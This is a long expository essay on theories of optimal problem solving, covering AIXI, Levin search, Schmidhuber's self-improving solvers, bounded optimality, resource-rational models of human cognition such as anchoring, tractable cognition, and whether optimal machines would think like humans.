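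One formal claim for AIXI's optimality was that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, because for each one there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Another claim was that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages rewards over all computable environments. But that average also depends on the choice of machine. With one choice AIXI scores close to the minimum, and with another a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

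Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result beyond AIXI to a wider range of agents that weigh up possible environments in this way.

Extra exploration helps because the agent then tests the threat. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever its prior. However, it has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because even the best possible policy can do no better from there. If no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks further and further ahead can learn to act optimally without extra exploration.

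So an agent's prior can matter as much as its method. A practical solver needs one that suits the problems it will actually face.

### Shorter codes from experience

Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s that a solver could improve its weights using problems it has already solved. If a piece of code recurs in successful programs, the solver can give it a short name. New programs that use that piece are then shorter, so universal search reaches them sooner.

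Suppose a solver takes 100 bits to write out in full but consists of three routines that worked on earlier problems. If the searcher keeps a library of 1,024 routines, each name takes 10 bits, so the solver can be written in 30 bits. This makes universal search faster by a factor of 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. If each test takes a millionth of a second, the search time falls from about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to about 18 minutes.

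In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a working system he built on this idea. The system permanently stores each successful program. When it gets a new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on programs that start from scratch. If earlier solutions don't help, it wastes only about half its time. Programs can also copy and edit stored code, or change how likely the search is to try each instruction next, so the system can learn to search better.

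Schmidhuber calls the system *nearly bias-optimal*. A perfectly bias-optimal searcher gives each program at most its initial probability times the total search time, and his system is about eight times slower. Bias-optimality doesn't measure whether the initial probabilities are sensible.

He tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with a language of 73 basic instructions. Starting from scratch, it couldn't solve more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. He then had it start with 30 easier tasks, which were to write n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. Its first programs were clumsy and worked only for small n. After about a third of a day, while working on n = 6, it found a short program that calls itself and works for every n.

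The system then returned to the Tower of Hanoi. Within about three more days, while working on three disks, it found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It used this program to solve every size up to 30, which takes more than a billion moves at 30 disks. At the time, conventional planning programs, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail above 15 disks.

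The first three of the ten instructions raise the probability of the instructions used in the earlier program for ones and twos, and don't move any disks. Some of those earlier instructions are also useful for writing another program that calls itself. Making them more probable raised the solution's probability from about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, equivalent to shortening its code from about 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken years.

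The experiment shows that learning on one kind of problem can speed up search on another, but Schmidhuber gave the system a lot of help. He chose the training tasks, provided instructions for moving disks and swapping the roles of pegs, and made the relevant instructions more likely in advance. He also calculated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200 bits of program in a minute, but 300 would be out of reach for centuries. Each new problem therefore has to be only a small step beyond what the solver has already learned.

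### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's problem solver can change its search probabilities, but parts of its method remain fixed. *Gödel Machines*, also by Schmidhuber, describes a design that can rewrite any part of its own software. The initial software includes an ordinary method for acting in the world and a program that searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and what is known about the environment.

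The machine changes its code only after proving that making a particular change now will achieve more of its goal than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the possibility of finding a better change later, so the proof also shows, given the machine's axioms, that waiting for an alternative is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls such changes globally optimal. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can improve that too, whereas AIXItl and Hutter's fastest algorithm always use the same exhaustive search for proofs.

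The machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful, either because no proof exists or because the proof is too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried about improvements for which no proof exists, and argues that humans can't do much without a proof either. I find this unconvincing, because people often adopt new methods after trying them a few times. The design also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find its first useful proof in a reasonable time.

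### How much faster can experience make a solver?

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) turn Solomonoff's idea into a theory that also covers language models. They consider only problems with a checker, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. If such a problem has an answer, a solver can always find one eventually, so experience can only make the solver faster. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this setting is narrow. In most real problems, a solver also has to learn what counts as success.

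It isn't obvious how to measure the time that a randomised solver needs. Suppose that a password consists of 40 random bits. A systematic search has about 2⁴⁰ candidates to try. Another solver guesses the first 10 bits and searches through the other 30. Its successful runs take only about 2³⁰ steps, but it guesses correctly only once in 2¹⁰ attempts, so it isn't really faster. Achille and Soatto therefore define the *proper time* of a solution as

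number of steps on the path to it ÷ probability of that path,

using the path for which this is smallest. It comes to about 2⁴⁰ for both solvers.

*Levin tree search* shows that this is a realistic measure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next step, so its possible lines of reasoning form a branching tree. The search always extends the unfinished line with the lowest ratio of length to probability. If the solution has a ratio of c, every line extended before the search reaches it has a ratio of at most c, so each line's length is at most c times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so their total length, and therefore the number of extensions, is at most c. If a solution has 1,000 steps and a probability of one in a million, the search finds it after at most about a billion extensions.

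Running the model until it succeeds can be much worse. If it has a 99 percent chance of finishing in 100 steps but otherwise runs forever, its average running time is infinite, while its proper time is only about 101 steps. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model isn't an optimal solver by itself and needs a search procedure that divides time among several lines of reasoning.

Their main theorem concerns how much faster a solver becomes after learning from data. If h is the path to the solution and D is the data, the best possible speed-up is given by

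log₂(speed-up) = K(h) − K(h | D),

where K(h | D) is the length of the shortest program that produces h when it can read D. The right-hand side is the information that the solution and the data share. In the example of the three routines, the code shrinks by 70 bits and the search becomes 2⁷⁰ times faster. A hint in a prompt works the same way, so ten bits of relevant information make the search about 1,000 times faster. As Achille and Soatto note, the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of proper time. It assumes that the path itself stays the same length, though experience may also reveal shortcuts.

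Another of their theorems limits the speed-up. Suppose that the training examples and the new solution come independently from the same source, and that the shortest program for this source has K bits. The examples can help only by providing information about the source, which is at most K bits, so the speed-up is at most 2ᴷ, however many examples there are.

Achille and Soatto argue that a solver gains most when the source is complex. If solutions came from Solomonoff's prior, which takes only a few lines to define, there would be almost nothing to learn. Their claim is compatible with the reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, which was that solvers can learn because the world is simple enough to have patterns. A source of pure coin tosses also has a very short program, and past tosses don't help with future ones. Experience helps most when the source contains a large stock of facts and methods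 that keep coming up.

The limit matters only for very simple sources. A source with a 1,000-bit program allows a speed-up by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to cancel the slowdown of universal search for a 1,000-bit solver.

Human writing seems to have no fixed limit of this kind. According to an empirical rule called Hilberg's law, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next grows as a power of their length, with an exponent of about 0.8. Achille and Soatto illustrate how this can happen with an imaginary text that states facts from an endless list, some constantly and others very rarely, so a reader always has more to learn. They calculate that, if the law holds, the training data should grow as the 1.25th power of the length of the solutions, which gives about 100,000 tokens of training data for solutions of 10,000 tokens. They call this a clear underestimate for a model trained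 from scratch, partly because a fact must appear several times before the model can identify it as useful.

The theory also implies that a solver with unlimited time needn't learn anything. Suppose a blind search takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A solver that has only 2⁴⁰ steps must get at least 60 bits of useful information from its training. With 2⁷⁰ steps it needs only 30 bits, and with 2¹⁰⁰ it needs none, because it can try everything. If training rewards only correct answers and doesn't penalise computation, a brute-force solver gets a perfect score. Achille and Soatto call such a solver a savant. They warn that larger models with more computing time could become more like savants, and suggest penalising the time a model takes.

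Such a solver could succeed without learning, so a perfect score alone isn't enough to tell whether a solver has learned a method or tried every possibility. That doesn't mean that training would produce a solver that doesn't learn. No computer can perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so every real solver has to learn something on hard problems.

Pressure to be fast also affects what a solver learns. Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that has to predict how things fall. The correct physical laws apply everywhere, but working out their consequences might take too long. The animal may do better to remember that feathers fall slowly, even though this is false in a vacuum.

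## The best procedure for a solver with limited resources

Only an animal with a slow brain does better by remembering that feathers fall slowly than by solving the equations of motion. AIXI and universal search do not account for such limits, so computer scientists and psychologists have looked for a standard that a real machine or brain could meet.

### The best program for a particular machine

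In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed judging a program against the others that the same machine could run. A program p is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a range of environments E if its expected score there, V(p, M, E), is at least as high as that of any other program M can run.

Some program always meets this standard, because only finitely many programs fit in a machine with limited memory. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one plays as well as any other under tournament rules, though nobody knows which one.

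A *perfectly rational* agent takes the best action at every moment given what it has perceived, as if thinking took no time. For chess and most other tasks, no program on any real computer can do this. A chess program could in principle find the best move by searching every line to the end of the game, but it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

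Bounded optimality depends on the machine. Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading postcodes and has five seconds before the next letter arrives. It can use one of three methods, whose scores and running times come from an example in Russell and Subramanian's paper.

| Method | Expected score | Time on a slow machine | Time on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
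| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The slow machine should use B, because C wouldn't finish in time and would score nothing. The fast machine should use C. So the best programs for the two machines use different methods, and they may have nothing in common at Marr's algorithmic level.

If letters arrive at unpredictable times, the best program may run several methods in turn. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks, where slower networks were more accurate. The best sequence ran a quick network first, so that the machine had some answer if the next letter came early. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, this sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a limited agent in an unpredictable world should have a range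 of default methods, from crude to sophisticated.

Finding the exact best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, for some fixed number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold in the worst case, for all sufficiently complex environments. The usual asymptotic optimality of algorithms is a special case.

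Under the looser standard, one program can handle every deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and uses the best answer it has when time runs out. A machine four times faster makes up for the wasted runs. The factor of four comes from doubling the time limit, as it did in Hutter's fastest algorithm.

In the letter example, this program does nothing for the one-second deadline, runs A twice, and then runs C. On the slow machine, it finishes C after 11 seconds. At the five-second deadline it has only A's answer, so it scores 0.2, whereas B would have scored 0.5. The program is optimal in the looser sense but a poor choice for the slow machine.

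Limited memory can also change which kind of strategy is best, as well as making an agent less precise. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues modelled an agent that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, with a reward in one of two places. They limited how many bits of information the agent could use about its situation, and calculated the behaviour that came closest to an unlimited agent's. When the rewards are at opposite edges, one bit is nearly enough, since the agent only has to tell "up" from "down". With less, it does best to hedge by going each way half the time. If one reward is closer or more frequent, it does best to specialise in that one.

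### Counting the cost of thinking

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best procedure for a person as the one that maximises

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

The time and attention a procedure uses count against it, because the person can't spend them on other decisions. The comparison includes only procedures that a human brain can carry out.

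A psychologist who uses this method first states the problem and its ideal solution. The psychologist then assumes a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, and derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against resource use. If the procedure's predictions don't match what people do, the psychologist revises the assumptions and starts again.

Working out the best procedure usually takes far more computing than using it, so doing so before each decision would make no sense. Lieder and Griffiths assume that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of this computing. A person can then use a simple rule without knowing why it is good. Those processes are limited too, so Lieder and Griffiths expect people's procedures to be close to the best one at most.

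The method measures how rational people are, whereas older debates asked whether they are rational or irrational. In one study of planning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible score for balancing good decisions against time spent, but they chose the same mental steps as the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time. So people can come close to the best score while thinking in a noticeably different way.

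### Why stopping early can be best

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. Those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although they knew the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon.

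Whether they stop *too* soon depends on the value of the time that further adjustment would take. Suppose a first guess is 40 units too low, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The solver loses one point for each unit of error in the final answer and three points for the time each adjustment takes. The first adjustment reduces the loss from error by 20 points, the second by 10 and the third by 5. A fourth would reduce it by only 2.5 points, less than the three points lost in time, so the best procedure stops after three adjustments and leaves the estimate 5 units too low. Starting from 40 units too high, it would end 5 units too high.

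If the weight on time doubles, the best procedure stops after two adjustments, with an error of 10. If the weight on errors doubles instead, the best procedure makes a fourth adjustment, which reduces the error to 2.5.

The person in the example knows only how much adjustment is usually worthwhile. Someone who knew that the guess was 40 units too low would correct it at once. The same number of adjustments always leaves the same fraction of the original distance, here one eighth, so a more distant anchor leaves a larger error. This fits earlier experiments in which the bias grew with the anchor's distance from the truth, at least until the anchor became absurd.

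*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) gives a more detailed model, in which a person tries a series of random changes to the current guess. The person always keeps a change that makes the guess more plausible. If a change makes it only a third as plausible, the person keeps it with probability one third. Statisticians use this procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to sample from complicated distributions. After enough changes, the starting point no longer matters. An upper limit on the expected error shrinks by a constant factor with each change tried, but every change takes the same amount of time. The best number of changes is therefore small, and some bias toward the starting point remains.

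The model predicts that people will adjust less when delays are heavily penalized and more when errors are. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested this by asking people to predict when a commuter would leave on a bus, given the timetable and when the commuter reached the stop. Participants could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second they took, in others 10 points for each unit of error, and in the rest they faced both penalties or neither.

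The table gives the average adjustment, as a share of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the researchers inferred each person's anchor from the pattern of answers. In the second, with 43 people, they supplied the anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time.

| Penalty | Inferred anchor | Supplied anchor |
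|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

As the model predicts, adjustments were largest when only errors were penalized and smallest when only time was. People clearly respond to a penalty on thinking time, but the experiments are weaker evidence that they stop adjusting at the best point. When errors carried no penalty, people gained nothing by adjusting, yet they still moved up to 44 percent of the way. The percentages also partly reflect the randomness of bus delays, because even an ideal predictor's guesses would vary less than the actual departure times. Lieder and colleagues add that they tested only two levels of each penalty, so people might simply switch between a fast mode and a careful one.

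### Costs chosen after the fact

A psychologist with enough freedom to set the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If people in the numerical example stopped with an error of 10 instead of 5, the psychologist could conclude either that they had thought too little or that an adjustment costs them six points rather than three. The last step of resource-rational analysis allows this kind of revision. If researchers always revised the model until the behaviour looked optimal, no observation could count against the claim that people do the best they can.

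Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, makes a related complaint. Lieder and Griffiths offer resource-rational analysis as a tool for researchers, but Rahnev thinks it sometimes turns into a claim that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths's response, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), describes the analysis as an advance in method that extends rational models to the processes behind behaviour. Their original article also says that a researcher may stop revising a model once it reflects the available evidence about people's limits, even if people still fall well short of it.

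The objection is much weaker when researchers set the penalties before they look at the behaviour. They did this in the bus experiments and predicted the direction of each change. Another good test is to derive a strategy before anyone has seen people use it. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best way to choose between bets whose payoffs are hidden until the player clicks on them. The search found that when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, a player should look only at payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that is good enough. Researchers hadn't known of this strategy, and a later experiment found people using it for just this kind of choice.

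People don't always use the best procedure. When they judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than the amount that would maximize their earnings. Their behavior could still be optimal if they dislike mistakes more than their pay implies, but someone would have to measure that dislike in a separate experiment. Without this kind of check, I would treat "resource-rational" as a description of the model rather than a finding about people.

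### Humanly optimal algorithms

Resource-rational analysis starts with an ideal solution and adds human limits, whereas Pantsar starts with the methods people use in mathematics. Pantsar argues that the computer scientist's best algorithm is often the wrong model of those methods.

The view Pantsar opposes borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what someone with full command of a skill can do, and *performance*, which is what they do on a given occasion, slips included. If competence means using the best algorithm, then slower methods are just poor performance and psychologists can ignore them. Some cognitive scientists justify this view by saying that evolution has optimised human thinking. Pantsar replies that the earliest known written numerals are only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to optimise mathematical thinking. He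 also argues that if nearly everyone who is good at a task uses a slower method, that method is part of competence.

Pantsar calls such a method a *humanly optimal algorithm*, meaning the one that works best for people with a certain education, even if a computer could solve the problem in fewer steps.

Pantsar considers fast multiplication a weak example because Karatsuba's method is faster than the standard method only for numbers so large that nobody multiplies them by hand.

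Pantsar finds diagrams more convincing. Bolzano's theorem states that if a continuous function is negative at one point and positive at another, it must be zero somewhere between them. Most students understand this once they see a curve that starts below a horizontal line and ends above it. Mathematicians don't accept the picture as a proof, so a student who draws it still has to write out the formal argument. Pantsar concludes that the student's procedure takes longer than the optimal one, which omits the drawing.

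His third example is the *distance effect*. People take longer to pick the larger of 4 and 5 than of 4 and 9. They are also slower with 71 and 65 than with 79 and 65, even though the first digits are enough to decide both cases, and training doesn't remove the effect. They seem unable to see a numeral without thinking of a rough quantity, and rough quantities are harder to tell apart when they are close.

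But unlike a diagram, which helps the person who draws it, the distance effect makes a problem needlessly hard, as Pantsar himself says. It belongs in an accurate model of human arithmetic, but it isn't "optimal" for anyone unless the habit of reading numerals as quantities helps elsewhere. Pantsar mentions that it might, since the habit lets people reject 23 + 56 = 15 at a glance.

The best method also depends on what people have learned. For example, children can multiply 12 × 34 by drawing groups of one and two lines for 12, then groups of three and four lines across them for 34. Counting the crossings in each region gives the hundreds, tens and ones of the answer. This example has 21 crossings, but 89 × 97 would have 272, so the method suits small digits. Children who have grown up with it may find it easier than the schoolbook method, but others usually don't. People trained on an abacus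 can also calculate by imagining one. Pantsar therefore expects humanly optimal algorithms to vary between cultures and, to some extent, between individuals.

### Does a diagram add steps?

Pantsar compares two procedures that reach the same proof, one with a diagram and one without. If the solver already knows the proof, the diagram is extra work. But a student who needs the diagram doesn't know the proof yet and has to search for it.

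Suppose a proof has ten steps and five moves look reasonable at each one. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible lines of argument. If a diagram rules out three of the five moves each time, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, remain. Even if drawing the diagram takes as much work as checking a thousand lines of argument, it reduces the total work by a factor of almost 5,000.

The picture for Bolzano's theorem gives this kind of help by suggesting the first step of a standard proof, which is to look at the midpoint of the interval. If the function is zero there, the search is over. Otherwise, one half of the interval still has a negative value at one end and a positive value at the other, so one can halve it again, and so on. The intervals close in on a single point, where the function must be zero because it is continuous.

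Pantsar agrees that a picture can be crucial for finding a solution, but thinks that computers generally gain nothing from one. Herbert Gelernter's geometry prover, built at IBM in the late 1950s, is a counterexample. It worked backwards from the theorem through intermediate claims that would establish it. It checked each claim against the coordinates of a diagram and dropped any that were false in the diagram, so it didn't have to try to prove them.

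A diagram adds steps to a finished proof but can remove far more from the search for one, so whether it is "suboptimal" depends on whether one counts the search. Pantsar is still right that the number of steps in the best algorithm doesn't tell us how people think. But in Russell and Subramanian's terms, a humanly optimal algorithm is roughly a bounded-optimal program for a human brain with a certain education, and drawing a diagram can be part of that program.

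### The tractable cognition thesis

Even if nobody knows which procedures people use, complexity theory can rule some out. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended the *tractable cognition thesis*, which holds that people can compute only functions that require a realistic amount of time and memory. If a theory of vision or reasoning says that people always solve a problem that requires more than that, the theory is wrong as it stands.

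For example, a theory might say that people calculate the exact probability of each explanation by considering every combination of the relevant facts. With 300 yes-or-no facts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so nobody could go through them all. Shortcuts exist when the facts are related in simple ways, but exact inference is NP-hard in general.

One version of the thesis equates "realistic" with polynomial time. Van Rooij considers this too strict, because an NP-hard problem can be easy when some feature of the input is small. Suppose a host has to drop at most k people from a guest list so that no two of those left have quarrelled. The host can pick any pair who have quarrelled, try dropping each person in turn, and repeat this for any quarrel that remains. Each choice doubles the number of cases, and there are at most k choices in a row. For 1,000 people and k = 10, the host would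 have to check at most half a million pairs in each of about 2,000 cases, or about a billion pairs in total. Trying every possible group of ten would require checking about 3 × 10²³ groups.

Computer scientists call such problems *fixed-parameter tractable*. The running time may grow exponentially with k but only polynomially with the rest of the input. Van Rooij proposes that human thinking is limited to problems of this kind, provided that k is small in the situations people meet. A psychologist can then keep a theory that people solve a problem that is intractable in general by saying which feature stays small, and can test whether people fail when that feature is large.

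Some problems are hard even to approximate, as the worst cases of Tetris are, so saying that people only approximate the ideal answer doesn't always explain how they handle problems too hard to solve exactly. The psychologist still has to say what people compute instead, and when it comes close to the ideal answer.

The thesis sets only an upper limit on human abilities. Many problems in P are far beyond anyone's abilities, and the thesis doesn't imply that people use the best procedure for the rest.

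### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues apply complexity theory to finding a human-like program rather than running one. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her learning method must use these examples to produce a program of limited length that behaves appropriately in new situations somewhat more often than chance. They prove that, in general, no method can do this in a feasible time unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

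The proof translates a known hard problem into the engineer's problem, much as Fraenkel and Lichtenstein did for chess. In the hard problem, a solver receives labelled examples and has to tell whether some short program predicts every label or no program of limited length does noticeably better than guessing. If the engineer had a fast learning method, one could give it these examples as situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. The program's success or failure would indicate which case holds, so the method would solve the hard problem quickly.

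Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future can at best be "decoys" that look human-like. Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that their proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that can learn from any distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones constructed to be hard. An engineer's method has to work only on the distribution that people produce, and nobody has shown that this distribution is hard to learn from. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would be difficult because it would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the built-in biases of particular learning systems, which may suit human behaviour.

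I think this objection succeeds. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so the same reasoning would apply to labelling photographs, which programs have learned to do far better than chance. Language models also predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. The theorem does rule out a fast method that learns every pattern a short program could produce. Anyone who expects a machine to learn human behaviour is therefore relying on that behaviour having some helpful structure, and the evidence for such structure is so far empirical.

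## The argument that an optimal solver would not think like a human

Doubling the speed of Russell and Subramanian's letter-sorting machine was enough to change which method it should use. Machines can differ from human brains by far more than a factor of two, so one might expect the best solvers to use methods that no person uses. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An optimal solver's problems and resources determine its procedure.
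2. Human procedures come from particular limits, such as a small working memory, and from human ancestry.
3. An optimal solver would have other limits and another history.

The conclusion is that an optimal solver would work differently from a person at Marr's algorithmic level, even when both give the same answers.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion false. A schoolchild and a computer running Python have very different limits and histories, but both multiply 20-digit numbers by the schoolbook method. So the argument is valid only with a further premise, that the differences between an optimal solver and humans change the procedure. And if problems and resources determine an optimal procedure, an optimal solver's history doesn't affect how it works. History would then matter only for people, who may have inherited habits that don't suit their present problems.

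Some problems have solvers with almost nothing in common. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe how a slime mould, a giant single cell, finds a short path through a maze. It spreads out as a network of tubes that carry fluid. Flow reinforces some tubes, and the network settles into short, well-connected paths, much as currents in an electrical circuit settle into the pattern that wastes least power. No part of the cell compares routes, as a person with a map would. Solé and colleagues argue that evolution tends to use a narrow range of workable designs, and that this range depends on historical accident, energy needs and ecology. Their argument supports the premise about human ancestry, but it doesn't show which designs are optimal.

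### Optimality without insight

The general solvers that have been proven optimal do not solve problems the way people do. Levin's universal search runs every program, and Hutter's fastest algorithm goes through every proof. Neither needs concepts, attention or insight. Achille and Soatto argue that insight becomes necessary only when a solver has to save time.

However, a solver that thinks like a person can have the same guarantee as Levin's. Suppose that some program H solves problems as people do, with concepts, analogies and hunches. A combined solver can give every second step to H and the remaining steps to Levin search, check each answer that either one produces, and stop when an answer passes. If H alone would take t steps and Levin search alone would take T, including the checks, the combined solver takes at most about

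2 × (the smaller of t and T)

steps. It is therefore never more than about twice as slow as Levin search. Against a rival program of L bits, the slowdown at most doubles, from 2ᴸ to 2ᴸ⁺¹. It still doesn't depend on the input, so the combined solver is also asymptotically optimal on problems with checkable answers. Hutter used the same reasoning to show that two schedules for universal search are equally good.

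In practice H would find nearly all the answers. Levin search needs billions of years to reach an 80-bit solver, so its half of the time would help only with answers short enough to guess. One could even give H 99 percent of the steps, and the combined solver would then think like a person almost all the time. This would slow H by about 1 percent and Levin search by a factor of 100, which is still a constant.

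Hutter's algorithm needs a different arrangement, because it also covers problems whose answers have no quick check. H might give a wrong answer, and nothing would catch the mistake. But a computer can always check a proof, so H could suggest proofs instead of answers. If the part of the algorithm that reads proofs spends half its time on H's suggestions and half on the full list, the fixed delay c_p at most doubles and the factor of 5 stays the same.

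This objection refutes the first premise when "optimal" means asymptotically optimal, because a solver can spend nearly all its time on any computation and still meet the guarantee. H could be a program that imitates an octopus, or one that does nothing. The argument still shows, more narrowly, that a solver can be asymptotically optimal without concepts or insight, so nobody can derive them from that kind of optimality.

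Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a stricter standard, and a solver that spends half its time on a hopeless search will usually fail to meet it. But this standard also concerns only the score, and several programs can tie for the best one. In the letter example, the faster machine finishes its best method after 3.5 seconds, and its score is the same whatever it does with the remaining 1.5 seconds. Fewer programs tie when time and memory are scarce, so the first premise is most plausible for solvers that have barely enough of both.

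### Three human limits

People are solvers of this kind. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) identifies limits on time, computation and communication as common to all the problems that people face.

People learn quickly because their time is limited. Early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a whole lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. Learning from so little data requires strong *inductive biases*, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Griffiths suggests that evolution provided these biases, a little like training on a larger data set before birth. Machines can often learn from more data instead. The language model GPT-3 was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without a break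 for over 5,000 years.

The length of a life also affects how long it makes sense to explore. An experiment is worth more when there are many chances left to use the result, as in AIXI's choice between two buttons. People should therefore explore when young and rely on what they know when old. Griffiths mentions this as a possible explanation of childhood.

Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's Cube take around 50 moves, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences and subgoals such as completing one side first. No position needs more than 20 moves, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table without much structure, whereas a human method fits in a booklet. Go experts have also found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what the moves were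 for. Griffiths's explanation is that such a move slightly improves the chance of an advantage many steps later and serves no particular subgoal.

The limits on human communication explain teaching, language and culture. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people use speech, writing and institutions such as scientific journals to pass on what they have learned. A group can then solve problems too large for one brain or one lifetime.

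Griffiths says that all vertebrates share these limits. Most vertebrates have nothing like human language or science, so the limits can explain why such abilities are useful but not why humans developed them. That explanation has to come from ancestry.

### A solver that copies its memory

If a solver could copy its memory and run for centuries, its copies would have no need to teach one another. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for a system that has already passed on its data. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggests that a population of programs that swap memories and skills might work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. Such programs would still need some common language to deal with people, or with systems that store memories in a different form.

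The solver should also explore more, because it has longer to use what it finds and its copies can share the results. Suppose trying an unfamiliar method takes 20 hours and has a one in ten chance of saving an hour on every later task. A person with 100 tasks left can expect to save only 10 hours, so the trial isn't worthwhile. A thousand copies with 100 tasks each need only one trial between them, and can expect to save 10,000 hours.

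With more data, the solver could also manage with weaker inductive biases. It might still use subgoals, since a long life and a good memory don't speed up each decision.

Griffiths applies the same reasoning to machines whose constraints resemble people's. A space probe has little power and a slow connection to Earth, and it must act without waiting for instructions. Griffiths expects a probe that can learn and decide under these conditions to have some human characteristics. Most machines don't need to be this self-sufficient.

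### Are other limits different enough?

Every physical solver has limits. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists several that no future hardware can escape, including the speed of light and quantum noise. *Less is More* (2025) points out that language models seem very fast only because they use heavy resources in parallel, after training that can last for weeks. This objection concerns the third premise, since an optimal solver's limits would differ from a human's, but perhaps only in degree.

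The objection is strong for subgoals. Suppose a problem offers ten options at every step. A solver a million times faster than a person can plan only six steps further ahead, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. If the solution has 14 steps, there are 10¹⁴ sequences to try. A solver that knows the right halfway point needs to try only 10⁷ sequences for each half, or 2 × 10⁷ in all. A person with this subgoal would therefore finish in a fifth of the time the faster solver needs without it. Griffiths is right that a solver with enough computing power doesn't need subgoals, but for many problems no machine could ever have enough.

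The Rubik's Cube is another example. It has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, too many for any practical table. When Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved in 2010 that 20 moves are always enough, they divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets and used symmetry to avoid dealing with most of them. The calculation still took about 35 years of processor time. A popular computer method, by Herbert Kociemba, first brings the cube into a position that a restricted set of turns can solve, and then uses only those turns. People also divide the problem, but few would choose this subgoal, because the cube usually still looks scrambled at that point.

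Other features should carry over for similar reasons. *Less is More* describes the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's proposal that the brain uses efficient codes to get as much information as possible through unreliable neurons. Any machine with limited or noisy connections could benefit from such codes.

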